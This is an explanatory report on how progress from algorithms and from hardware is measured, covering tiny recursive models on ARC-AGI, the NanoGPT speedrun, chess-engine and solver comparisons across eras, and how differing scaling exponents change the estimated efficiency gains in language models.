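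*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) used a far smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and improves a draft answer over as many as 16 rounds. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, the original test, and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%. The best large model in the paper's comparison, a system built around Grok 4, scored 79.6% and 29.4%, and large models have since scored much higher.

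The tiny network has few parameters but uses a lot of computation. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, or about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 30% utilisation. To answer one puzzle, the network processes 900 grid cells 21 times in each of 16 rounds, and repeats this for 1,000 transformed copies of the puzzle before taking the most common answer. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning (an assumed length) would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

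When DeepSeek R1 and the tiny network are compared at a score both reach, such as 15% on ARC-AGI-1, which one is cheaper depends on how training is counted. DeepSeek R1 costs about one-sixth as much per use. When the full cost of training is added, the tiny network costs about 1/10,000 as much as DeepSeek R1. If DeepSeek R1's training cost is instead divided among 10,000 tasks, the two cost roughly the same.

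Even this assumes that training and use can be cleanly separated. The tiny network trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will be tested on, and a new set of puzzles requires more training. Spread over the 400 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, its training takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per puzzle, about a thousand times what DeepSeek R1 uses to answer one. CompressARC has no separate training stage. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that this 76,000-parameter network starts from random values on each puzzle, trains for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

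The Tiny Recursive Model also contains more human knowledge than its size suggests. Its developer supplied the transformations (rotations, reflections, shifts and swapped colours) that do not change a puzzle's rule. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. On a maze task, rotating and reflecting the training mazes without recomputing the shortest paths cut the network's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%, because the transformed paths no longer followed the rule for choosing between equally short routes. With the paths recomputed, accuracy reached 94.5%.

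The same design doesn't work on every task either. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best version for Sudoku solved 87.4% of hard puzzles but none of the mazes, and she had to swap one component to reach 85.3% on the mazes. The training recipe is more general than a Sudoku solver but less general than a language model, so it doesn't fit well as either a specialised program or a general learner.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The small networks support this concern, since they score well on ARC-AGI but can do nothing else.

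Specialised systems drop out of the comparison at higher scores on ARC-AGI-2. The simplified network that Glass and colleagues built reaches 8.3%, and the best related design they cite, which is twice as deep and trained for twice as long, reaches 16.0%. Chollet and colleagues report that in late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and 54% at $31 per task with added software that made it check and revise its answers. The winner of that year's contest, a heavily specialised system, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. A pooled series with a 20% threshold would include that winner, but one with a 50% threshold would contain only large general models.

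### Tuning a general recipe to one target

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants have eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The starting point, a 2024 reproduction of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, took 45 minutes. Contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Wang (2026) reports a time of 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

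That is a 35-fold fall in a little over two years, or around fivefold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that nearly all of the gain comes from using fewer FLOP, but it estimates a rate of only 1.6-fold a year, mostly because it measures over a longer period. It spreads a total gain of about 30-fold over the seven years since GPT-2 came out, because the contest's starting recipe was essentially a 2019 design. The longer period seems better for a forecast. The first contestants could draw on five years of published improvements, so the contest's early pace reflects how quickly people adopted known ideas as well as how quickly they found new ones.

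The contest holds the training text fixed, so it doesn't measure gains from better text. According to the same analysis, including those gains and better use of the text would raise the total to around 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, though the contribution from data is much less certain. Models trained on one modern dataset match GPT-2's score on a common-sense test with far fewer tokens, but perhaps only because the dataset's text resembles the test. If so, this would be what Chollet calls buying skill with data.

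The cost of reproducing the largest GPT-2 has fallen further. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training it cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall, or 2.5-fold a year. Hardware became roughly ten times cheaper per FLOP over much of that period. Excluding the hardware gains leaves a factor of about 60, or 1.8-fold a year, for algorithms, data and better use of the chips.

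Speed contests encourage entrants to tune their methods to the specific target. The founder of the NanoGPT contest has acknowledged that some of its tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale. In nanochat, a related project, the batch size (the amount of text processed per training step) had been tuned for a small model, and doubling it helped a larger one, according to Mintlify. Still, the contest's gains look similar in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so most of the improvement seems to come from changes that aren't specific to one model size, at least within that range.

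The search for better settings uses compute that the contest does not count. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents working on a version of the contest scored by number of training steps. They made about 10,000 runs, using some 14,000 chip-hours, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. An average run took 1.4 chip-hours, so a 2% reduction saves 0.028 chip-hours per run. It would take 500,000 runs of that small model to save as much compute as the search used, so the search only makes sense if its findings carry over to larger models.

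### When to include specialised programs

Leaving specialised programs out makes sense when the forecast is about new abilities. Nobody has written a program for a task that nobody knows how to do, and the price of a calculator doesn't help predict when such a task will become affordable. When a general method becomes ten times cheaper to run, it does so for thousands of tasks at once, whereas programmers have to write a new specialised program for each task. Exclusion also keeps human design work, which the analyst doesn't count, from obscuring the trend in the inputs that are counted.

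But people who need a task done will use whatever does it most cheaply. Multiplication is already cheap, so it would be a mistake to forecast that better language models will soon make it affordable. The same mistake is harder to spot for less familiar tasks. If a specialised program already does the job, a cheaper general learner makes no difference to the buyer until it costs less than the program. General systems can also call such programs as tools, so the two don't always compete.

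Including hand-built programs also limits the analyst's discretion. Stockfish, the Tiny Recursive Model and a speed-contest recipe all fall between the two categories, so an analyst who may exclude any of them can change the measured rate by choosing which to leave out. A workable test for classifying a system is what a developer must redo to move it to a new task. Stockfish needs new code; the Tiny Recursive Model needs new training data, new transformations and sometimes a new component; and a language model may need only a new prompt.

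The choice of series should depend on the question. To estimate the cost of a task that programs already do, the analyst should use the pooled minimum, including the cost of labour if the program has yet to be written. To measure the pace of general learning, the analyst should exclude specialised programs and state the rule for excluding them. Where the two series differ, as they do for chess and arithmetic, readers who see only one may apply it to the wrong question.

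## Old programs on new machines: chess engines and mathematical solvers

Chess engines and mathematical solvers have some of the longest records of progress among specialised programs. Many old versions still work, so researchers can run a program from the 1990s and a current one on the same machine to see how much of the progress came from better algorithms rather than faster hardware. The result still depends on the performance level at which they compare the two.

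### Christiano's two tests

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment on two chess engines from very different eras. Each engine should be close to the best of its era and run on typical hardware from that time. He suggested Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, and a recent version of Stockfish. The experiment has two parts, and the names used for them below are not standard.

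- In the scale-down test, the old engine plays on its own old hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
- In the scale-up test, the new engine plays on its own new hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs to compete with it.

Christiano uses made-up figures to show how far apart the answers could be. The new engine might win with 1% of the old machine's compute, a 100-fold gain, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new machine's compute to keep up, a 10,000-fold gain between the same two programs.

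The answers differ because programmers write an engine for the machines they expect it to run on. If a machine can examine only a few thousand positions per move, nobody adds a technique that helps only beyond ten million. Later programmers do add such techniques, which contribute little when the new engine runs on a slow machine. The scale-down test therefore measures improvement on the kind of machine the old engine was written for, while the scale-up test also includes adaptation to bigger computers. Christiano expects most published rates to fall between the two. He adds that the scale-down test understates progress to the extent that people have stopped working on engines for very slow machines.

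He wanted to know how far software would improve if research effort grew enormously. Gains from adapting software to bigger computers are a poor guide to that, because they require bigger computers.

### Stockfish on a 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had already done most of a scale-down test. He took Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with no neural network, and limited how many positions it could search per game. He simulated 10,000 games in which the engine played slower copies of itself and older engines. He then converted the search limits into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and matched each speed to the year an ordinary computer reached it. He puts the error in the compute figures at about 20%, and certainly below 50%.

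Stockfish 8 had an Elo rating of about 3,400 at 2019 speeds. Its rating fell to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100 MHz Intel 486 chip, on sale in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS, whereas IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish 8 and past engines was two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gap was smaller on the slower machines of the late 1980s, because no algorithm can do much with so few operations.

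Extra compute also improves play less as the total grows. The engine Houdini 3 gained 303 Elo points when it searched 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000, but only 79 when it searched 4 million instead of 2 million.

Christiano used Hippke's curves to estimate how much modern algorithms or modern hardware would have helped a team at the 1995 championship. The team could have won with about 50 times less compute than the winner if it had modern algorithms, or while spending well over 1,000 times less on compute if it had modern hardware. By this measure, software mattered several times less than hardware. But for reaching the playing strength of 2015, Christiano concludes that software mattered far more, because the old algorithms basically can't be scaled up to that level.

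Adamczewski (2022) compared engines at a fixed clock speed and found that hardware was roughly twice as important as software in explaining the historical gains. This result agrees in direction with the estimate for 1995 but disagrees with the one for 2015.

### Old engines on new machines

Hippke attempted the other half of Christiano's experiment in July 2021. Early versions of Fritz would not work with current testing software, so he used Rebel 6, a leading engine of the early 1990s. Stockfish 13 won all 1,000 games of a first run, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much. He then rented cloud servers and ran 1,911 more games, giving both engines the same hardware and time. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which implies a gap of 941 ± 63 points.

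Stockfish 13 rates about 3,630 at that speed, so Rebel would rate about 2,689 on a modern machine. Rebel rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1996, which means that roughly 200 times as much compute added 274 points. Stockfish 13 on a modern machine rates 1,215 points higher than Rebel on the Pentium, and Hippke attributes 23% of that gap to compute and 77% to algorithms.

This split depends on upgrading the hardware before the algorithm. Stockfish 13 needs to search only about 20,000 positions per move to match Rebel's strength on modern hardware, and Rebel could search about 90,000 on the old Pentium. In that range, Houdini 3 gained between 150 and 210 points each time the number of positions searched doubled. If Stockfish 13 gains about as much and searches as fast as Rebel did, it would rate close to 3,090 on the Pentium. Upgrading the algorithm first would then add about 670 points and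 upgrading the hardware second would add about 540, which raises the hardware share from 23% to 45%.

The 274-point gain from hardware is also uncertain, because the ratings of 2,415 and 3,630 come from different lists. If one list rated the same engines 100 points higher than the other, the gain would change by more than a third.

The same experiments roughly show how much Christiano's two tests can differ. Scaled down, Stockfish 13 matched Rebel with about 800 times fewer positions per move. Rebel was so far behind that we can only extrapolate how much compute it would need to match Stockfish. It gained 36 points per doubling from the 200-fold increase in compute. At that rate, it would need another 26 doublings, or 80 million times as much compute. At 70 points per doubling, a figure that chess programmers often quote, it would need about 11,000 times as much. Returns diminish at high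 compute, so even 80 million could be too low.

Over a shorter period, the tests give similar results. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. When Stockfish 13's compute was reduced instead, it matched Stockfish 3 with 0.375 million positions per move against 10 million, a factor of 27, although Hippke played only ten games at that setting. Typical hardware improved only eightfold over those years, so the programmers had less new computing power to adapt to. A 30-fold gain in eight years is about 1.5-fold a year.

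### Ratings, memory and training compute

Ratings exaggerate progress when an engine plays mostly against its own earlier versions. In the Stockfish team's own tests, version 13 is 631 points stronger than version 3. On a public list that ranks many different engines, the difference is 379 points. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much compute raised its rating by 189 points, which is 30% of the first difference and 50% of the second. The share of progress credited to hardware depends on the choice of opponents. A compute factor is less affected because it requires only finding the point at which two engines score equally, though Christiano recommends checking it against a third engine.

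Old machines also had little memory. Hippke kept memory constant when he slowed Stockfish 8 and conceded that this might be unrealistic for the oldest computers, while Christiano wanted the experimenter to match the old machine's memory. A program must fit in memory to run at all, but beyond that the amount of memory seems to make little difference to Stockfish, because changing the size of its table of stored positions moves its rating by only a few points.

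Neural networks reach that limit sooner. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies on a large trained network, would rate about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 reaches that level with about half the compute. Hippke found that Leela's strength falls off faster than Stockfish's as the machine gets slower. With a modern graphics card, Leela topped *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022), 15 points ahead of Stockfish 13. A comparison on a 1990s processor would make Leela's design look like a step backwards.

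Recent versions of Stockfish use a small neural network called an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). It runs well on ordinary processors but must first be trained on a very large number of positions. A match between two engines does not measure the compute used for this training. Christiano therefore asked experimenters to exclude learned components, opening books and endgame tables if producing them took more compute than people had available in the old engine's day. Otherwise, some of the progress attributed to human research would come from large computers. He preferred a version of Stockfish from before NNUE for the same reason.

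The hidden contribution could be very large in Go. One commenter on Christiano's post notes that KataGo, running on a single processor core and evaluating its network once per move, plays at a rating of about 2,300 on a public Go server. Older programs can't reach that rating even on large computing clusters. The commenter credits the difference mainly to hardware that made it practical to train such networks. If so, a scale-down test on KataGo would record a huge algorithmic gain that nobody could have achieved on the old hardware.

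The 50-fold estimate for the 1995 championship uses Stockfish 8, so it includes no hidden neural network training. The 27-, 32- and 800-fold figures do include such training because they use Stockfish 13. So does an estimate relayed in *Software vs hardware* (2022), a chess programming forum discussion. A Stockfish developer reckoned that from about 2010 to 2022, software advances were worth a factor of 400 and better processors a factor of 10. The software gain works out to about 1.7-fold a year, slightly faster than the rate from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13.

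### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the best values for a set of quantities, such as how much each factory should make, when the goal and all the constraints are linear. Bixby, in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, describes George Dantzig's work from 1947 as central to solving such problems on computers. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers since, for example, a company can't open half a warehouse. This makes the problems much harder. Solvers typically split the possibilities into branches and use bounds on the best result each branch could achieve to discard some without searching them.

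Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared commercial solvers from around 2001 with solvers from around 2020 on one modern computer. Different solvers are fastest on different problems, sometimes by a factor of 1,000, so the team used the fastest old solver and the fastest new one for each problem, as if the user always knew which to pick.

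To measure hardware separately, Koch and colleagues ran one piece of solver code, which had barely changed, on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern processor. The average time for 16 problems fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, a speedup of about 20-fold. When the modern processor's other cores were busy, the average time rose to 121 seconds and the speedup fell to about ninefold.

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Combined |
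|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20-fold | 9-fold | 180-fold |
| Mixed-integer programming | 20-fold | 50-fold | 1,000-fold |

The 50-fold algorithmic gain equals 22% a year, but some of it comes from hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores at once, while the old mixed-integer solvers could use only one. The 20-fold hardware figure comes from single-core code, so it leaves out the benefit of the extra cores. Programmers had to redesign their software to use those cores, so this is a clear case of adaptation to new machines. Koch and colleagues also warn that developers had tuned the newer solvers on the public problem collections used in the test, which may exaggerate progress.

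Gains on individual problems varied widely around the average. On nine problems that the researchers ran with old software on the old machine and new software on the new one, the combined gain ranged from 33-fold to more than 43,000-fold. The largest gains came where new techniques nearly eliminated the search through branches. One problem went from 687,056 branching steps to 915.

Extra compute also helps the old solvers more on linear problems than on mixed-integer ones. Given enough time and memory, the old linear solvers could finish every linear problem in the test that the new ones could. But no old solver could finish 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems in the 2017 benchmark collection within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those. More time would have helped the old solvers only a little, since just 14 problems took them between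 2 and 24 hours. Christiano's scale-up test would give a moderate number for linear programming, but perhaps no practical number for many mixed-integer problems.

Progress in linear programming has slowed sharply. An earlier study by Bixby, which Koch and colleagues summarise, found that algorithms contributed a gain of about 1,000-fold between 1987 and 2001, or 1.6-fold a year. The ninefold gain over the next two decades works out to only 1.12-fold a year. The studies used different solvers and problems, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference. A forecaster extrapolating the earlier rate from 2001 would have predicted a gain of nearly 20,000-fold by 2021.

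More recent surveys give little reason to lower the mixed-integer figures. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speedup from algorithms and hardware since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. The lower end matches Koch and colleagues' 1,000-fold figure. The survey also reports that graphics chips, which no leading solver used in 2020, are increasingly used for linear programming. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, several solvers launched by Chinese companies since 2019 now rank among the top performers on standard benchmarks. A new comparison would have to include them.

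### Time limits and unsolved problems

In every such study, researchers have to decide how to treat runs that don't finish. Suppose an old solver takes 100, 10,000 and 10 million seconds on three problems, and a new one takes 10, 100 and 1,000. The speedups are 10, 100 and 10,000. Researchers usually average speedups with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n ratios, which is 215 here. A time limit that cuts off any of these runs lowers that average if the experimenter records an unfinished run as having taken exactly the limit.

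| Treatment | Recorded speedups | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 10, 100, 10,000 | 215 |
| Limit of 100,000 seconds | 10, 100, 100 | 46 |
| Limit of 10,000 seconds | 10, 100, 10 | 22 |
| Third problem left out | 10, 100 | 32 |
| Limit of 100,000 seconds, plus a fourth problem neither solver finishes | 10, 100, 100, 1 | 18 |

The solvers are the same in every row. If the old solver would never finish the third problem, there is no true average, but every row with a time limit still has a number.

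The effect is just as large in real data. Koch and colleagues calculated the mixed-integer speedup on the 2017 collection under different rules, including the common practice of counting an unfinished run as ten or a hundred times the time limit.

| Unfinished run counted as | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

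They instead reported the 50-fold speedup on problems that both generations could solve, and separately gave the number of problems that only the new solvers could solve. This is more informative, but the 50-fold figure leaves out the problems on which progress was greatest. It also leaves out some failures, because they excluded problems that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours. Five problems from a 2003 collection remained unsolved despite years of effort.

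Bixby's own record of mixed-integer solvers, which forecasters often cite, used a time limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. He tested successive releases of the solver CPLEX on 1,852 problems with the hardware held fixed. Within the limit, the 1991 release solved 15% of them and the 2007 release 67%. Nobody knows how long the 1991 release would have needed for the other 85%. Hernandez and Brown point out that the limit makes early solvers look stronger than they were, so the measured gain is conservative. But they also note that Bixby had reason to show large improvements, because he was running Gurobi, a company that sells solvers.

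Such a time limit can make a speedup look much smaller than it was. Slides from Gurobi (2015) report that the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve a production-planning model with 1.6 million variables, while the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds on the same computer, a 43,500-fold speedup. If the testers had stopped the old version at 30,000 seconds and recorded that as its time, they would have reported a speedup of about 500-fold.

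Published estimates of total progress in mixed-integer solvers vary widely. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites an estimated 780,000-fold speedup from algorithms alone between 1991 and 2015. Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 releases of CPLEX found an average speedup of 68-fold. If both figures measured the same thing, solvers would have improved more than 11,000-fold between 2007 and 2015, or more than threefold a year. That is implausible, because another study found an average gain of less than fivefold between 2002 and 2012. The difference probably comes mostly from which problems each study included and how it treated unfinished runs.

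### The SAT time leap

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared algorithms and hardware by counting solved problems rather than calculating a speedup for either. A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. The researchers ran three old solvers on a computer from 2019 and three new solvers on a computer from 1999, a Pentium III running at 467 MHz. They also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem.

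| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Any of the three old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 124 problems between them, as did the old solvers on the new computer. The new solvers averaged slightly more problems each, 94 against 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

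The table also shows adaptation to hardware. From a baseline of 87 solved problems, better hardware alone adds 37, as do better algorithms alone. Together they add 111, so a third of the improvement appears only when new solvers run on new machines. MapleSat19, which won the main SAT contest of 2019, was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. The researchers had no firm explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily to modern hardware.

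They found a similar pattern in solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to illustrate successive generations of methods. Because Knuth wrote them all in the same style, the differences between them come mainly from the methods. Clause learning, which spread in the late 1990s, lets a solver record why a line of search failed so it can avoid repeating the mistake. On the 1999 computer, Knuth's basic search solved 6 problems and his clause-learning solver solved 31. On the 2019 computer, they solved 4 and 98, so the newer method's advantage was much larger on the faster machine.

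The choice of problems limits what the experiment can show. The researchers rejected one collection because it was too easy for new solvers, and passed over recent contest problems because many were too large for the old computer. They wanted problems that old solvers could sometimes solve. Had they used today's largest problems, the old solvers would presumably have failed on any computer, and algorithms would have looked much more important.

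### Variation between fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records from SAT solving, games, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Improvements were mostly small and frequent, and progress was fairly smooth over the years.

The rates varied widely. SAT solvers in regular contests improved by 5–15% a year, while some mixed-integer solvers roughly doubled in speed each year. Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, about half of it from hardware. The largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Computing power rose 10,000-fold in that time, and Grace could not tell how much of the factoring progress came from hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats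 her overall estimate, but with low confidence and without updating it for later developments.

Other surveys also find that rates of improvement vary widely. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examined 113 families of algorithms and found that around half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough for people to use them in new ways. *Algorithmic progress in language models* likewise describes earlier research as showing that some fields stagnate while others improve rapidly.

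The fields with good records are probably not typical. Grace argues that people are more likely to report on an algorithm when it has improved quickly, and that researchers make faster progress on what they can easily measure. Mixed-integer programming, the fastest-improving case in her collection, had come to attention because of its improvement. She trusts contests more than histories written afterwards, and for SAT the histories did show significantly faster progress.

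Chess may be biased the other way. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that a field has a long, steady record only if no sudden breakthrough ended the work. The commenter claimed that for some other problems, a single paper has cut the compute required by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases among problems that people had cared about beforehand. Neither offered a systematic count, and Sherry and Thompson's survey doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it counts families of algorithms without regard to how much people cared about improving each one.

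Specialised programs can thus go on improving for decades after they become useful, even without better hardware. Better algorithms have hardly changed the amount of computation a pocket calculator needs for each multiplication, so it is a poor model for chess engines or solvers. This affects any forecast of when a general learner will need less computation than a specialised program for the same task. If the learner starts out needing a million times as much computation and improves 2.8-fold a year, it will take about 13 years to match a program that does not improve. If the program improves by 22% a year, as mixed-integer solvers did, the learner will take about 17 years.

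## Why the measured rate changes with the reference algorithm and the scale

The newest SAT solvers and chess engines gained more from fast computers than their predecessors did, and neural networks behave similarly. If a new training method makes better use of extra compute than an old one, its measured advantage grows with the compute budget, even without further algorithmic improvements.

### Two curves with different slopes

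A language model's reducible loss, the part above the floor, usually falls as a power of training compute. Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of aC^(−α) after C FLOP, and a new one has a'C'^(−α') after C' FLOP. They perform equally well when

aC^(−α) = a'C'^(−α')

Solving for C' and dividing C by the result gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C ÷ C' = (a/a')^(1/α') × C^(1 − α/α')

If the exponents α and α' are equal, C is raised to the power zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If α' is larger, the new method's curve is steeper and the gain grows without limit as C grows.

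If α = 0.08 and α' = 0.10, the gain is proportional to C^0.2. If compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, roughly the recent pace of the largest training runs, the gain rises by a factor of 4.1^0.2, or about 33%, each year, even though neither method changes.

Expressing the gain in terms of the new method's compute, C', changes the exponent. The gain is then (a/a')^(1/α) × C'^(α'/α − 1), which here is proportional to C'^0.25 and rises 42% a year. The table assumes the two methods start out equally good.

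| Years of 4.1-fold growth | Growth in compute | Gain, if this is the old method's compute | Gain, if this is the new method's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 5 | 1,160-fold | 4.1-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 10 | 1.3 million-fold | 17-fold | 34-fold |

Christiano's scale-down and scale-up tests for chess engines differ in the same way, since the scale-down test fixes the old program's compute and the scale-up test fixes the new program's.

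Effective compute is still a consistent measure if the forecaster uses one reference method throughout. In the example, a developer using the new method increases its effective compute 5.8-fold in a year measured against the old method (4.1 × 1.42) and 4.1-fold measured against the new one. Reducible loss falls 13% either way, because 5.8^(−0.08) equals 4.1^(−0.10). But a forecaster who combines the 5.8-fold growth with the new method's steeper curve will predict a 16% fall, because this counts the benefit of the steeper curve twice.

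### Where the 22,000-fold estimate came from

The best-known figure for total progress in language models is an extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* calculated that progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, using an equation fitted to published results for about 230 models. The equation assumes that each year of better methods multiplies a model's effective size and effective data by constant factors, whatever the model's scale. The fitted halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

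Because the gains compound, that number is sensitive to both the halving time and the length of the period. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives 7,400-fold, while the ends of the confidence interval give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Counting ten years instead of nine raises the central figure to 20,000-fold.

The paper calls the extrapolation naive. None of its comparisons shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, let alone 22,000-fold, partly because early researchers had no reason to train their models with enormous amounts of compute. It also warns that some recent methods might do little for small models, and says it has no compelling evidence that modern techniques would let a very small model match a much larger one.

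The equation could not have revealed such an effect for the Transformer, because it treats the switch to Transformers as a fixed percentage cut in reducible loss at every scale. That cut corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Versions of the equation that let the exponents change over time predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred version, so the historical data are compatible with either kind of progress.

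### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They started with a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them after | 1.87-fold |
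| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simplified way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09-fold |
| Recent learning-rate schedules | Earlier ones | Under 1.05-fold |

The efficiency gains measured for individual components don't multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate the original 2017 Transformer, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Much of the loss from reverting a single component comes from its mismatch with the rest of the model. The researchers compare this to putting a Model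 T engine into a modern car, where it would probably work worse than it did in a Model T.

The combined gains also depend on how they are estimated. Curves fitted across many model sizes give 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. On any of these estimates, the total at this small scale is under tenfold, thousands of times smaller than the figure the researchers set out to explain.

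### LSTMs fall behind as compute grows

They therefore trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

| Method | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with 2017 components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

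Nearly all of the change in slope came with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Later components moved the whole curve but barely tilted it. Putting the published constants into the formulas above gives the gain of the modern Transformer over the LSTM:

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain, if this is the LSTM's compute | Gain, if this is the Transformer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7-fold | 15-fold |
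| 10²⁰ | 93-fold | 540-fold |
| 10²³ | 650-fold | 7,900-fold |

The efficiency gain from Transformers "at 10²³ FLOP" can therefore mean either of two figures, which differ by a factor of 12. Even the larger one is well below Epoch AI's figure of 20,000 for the same comparison.

The other large contribution was a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any increase in compute (C) on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. In 2022 the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla found that both should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the OpenAI team's error to its small models, its omission of some parameters from the count and its fixed warm-up period.

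Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training models. They assumed that DeepMind's equation for loss is correct and worked out how much compute Kaplan's rule would waste.

| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0-fold |
| 10²² | 3.4-fold |
| 10²³ | 7.3-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 18-fold |

The two rules agree near 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range Kaplan's team had studied, and diverge at larger and smaller scales. A developer who corrected the mistake while training small models would have seen almost no gain. Between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain rises by about 70% for each 4.1-fold increase in compute.

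The revised version of the paper extends these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, adds the smaller gains, and reconstructs a total of 3,360-fold. The first version gave 6,930-fold, which later papers still quote. Better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between the revised total and 22,000. The two totals also cover slightly different periods, since Gundlach and colleagues describe theirs as starting in 2012, while the earlier extrapolation began in 2014.

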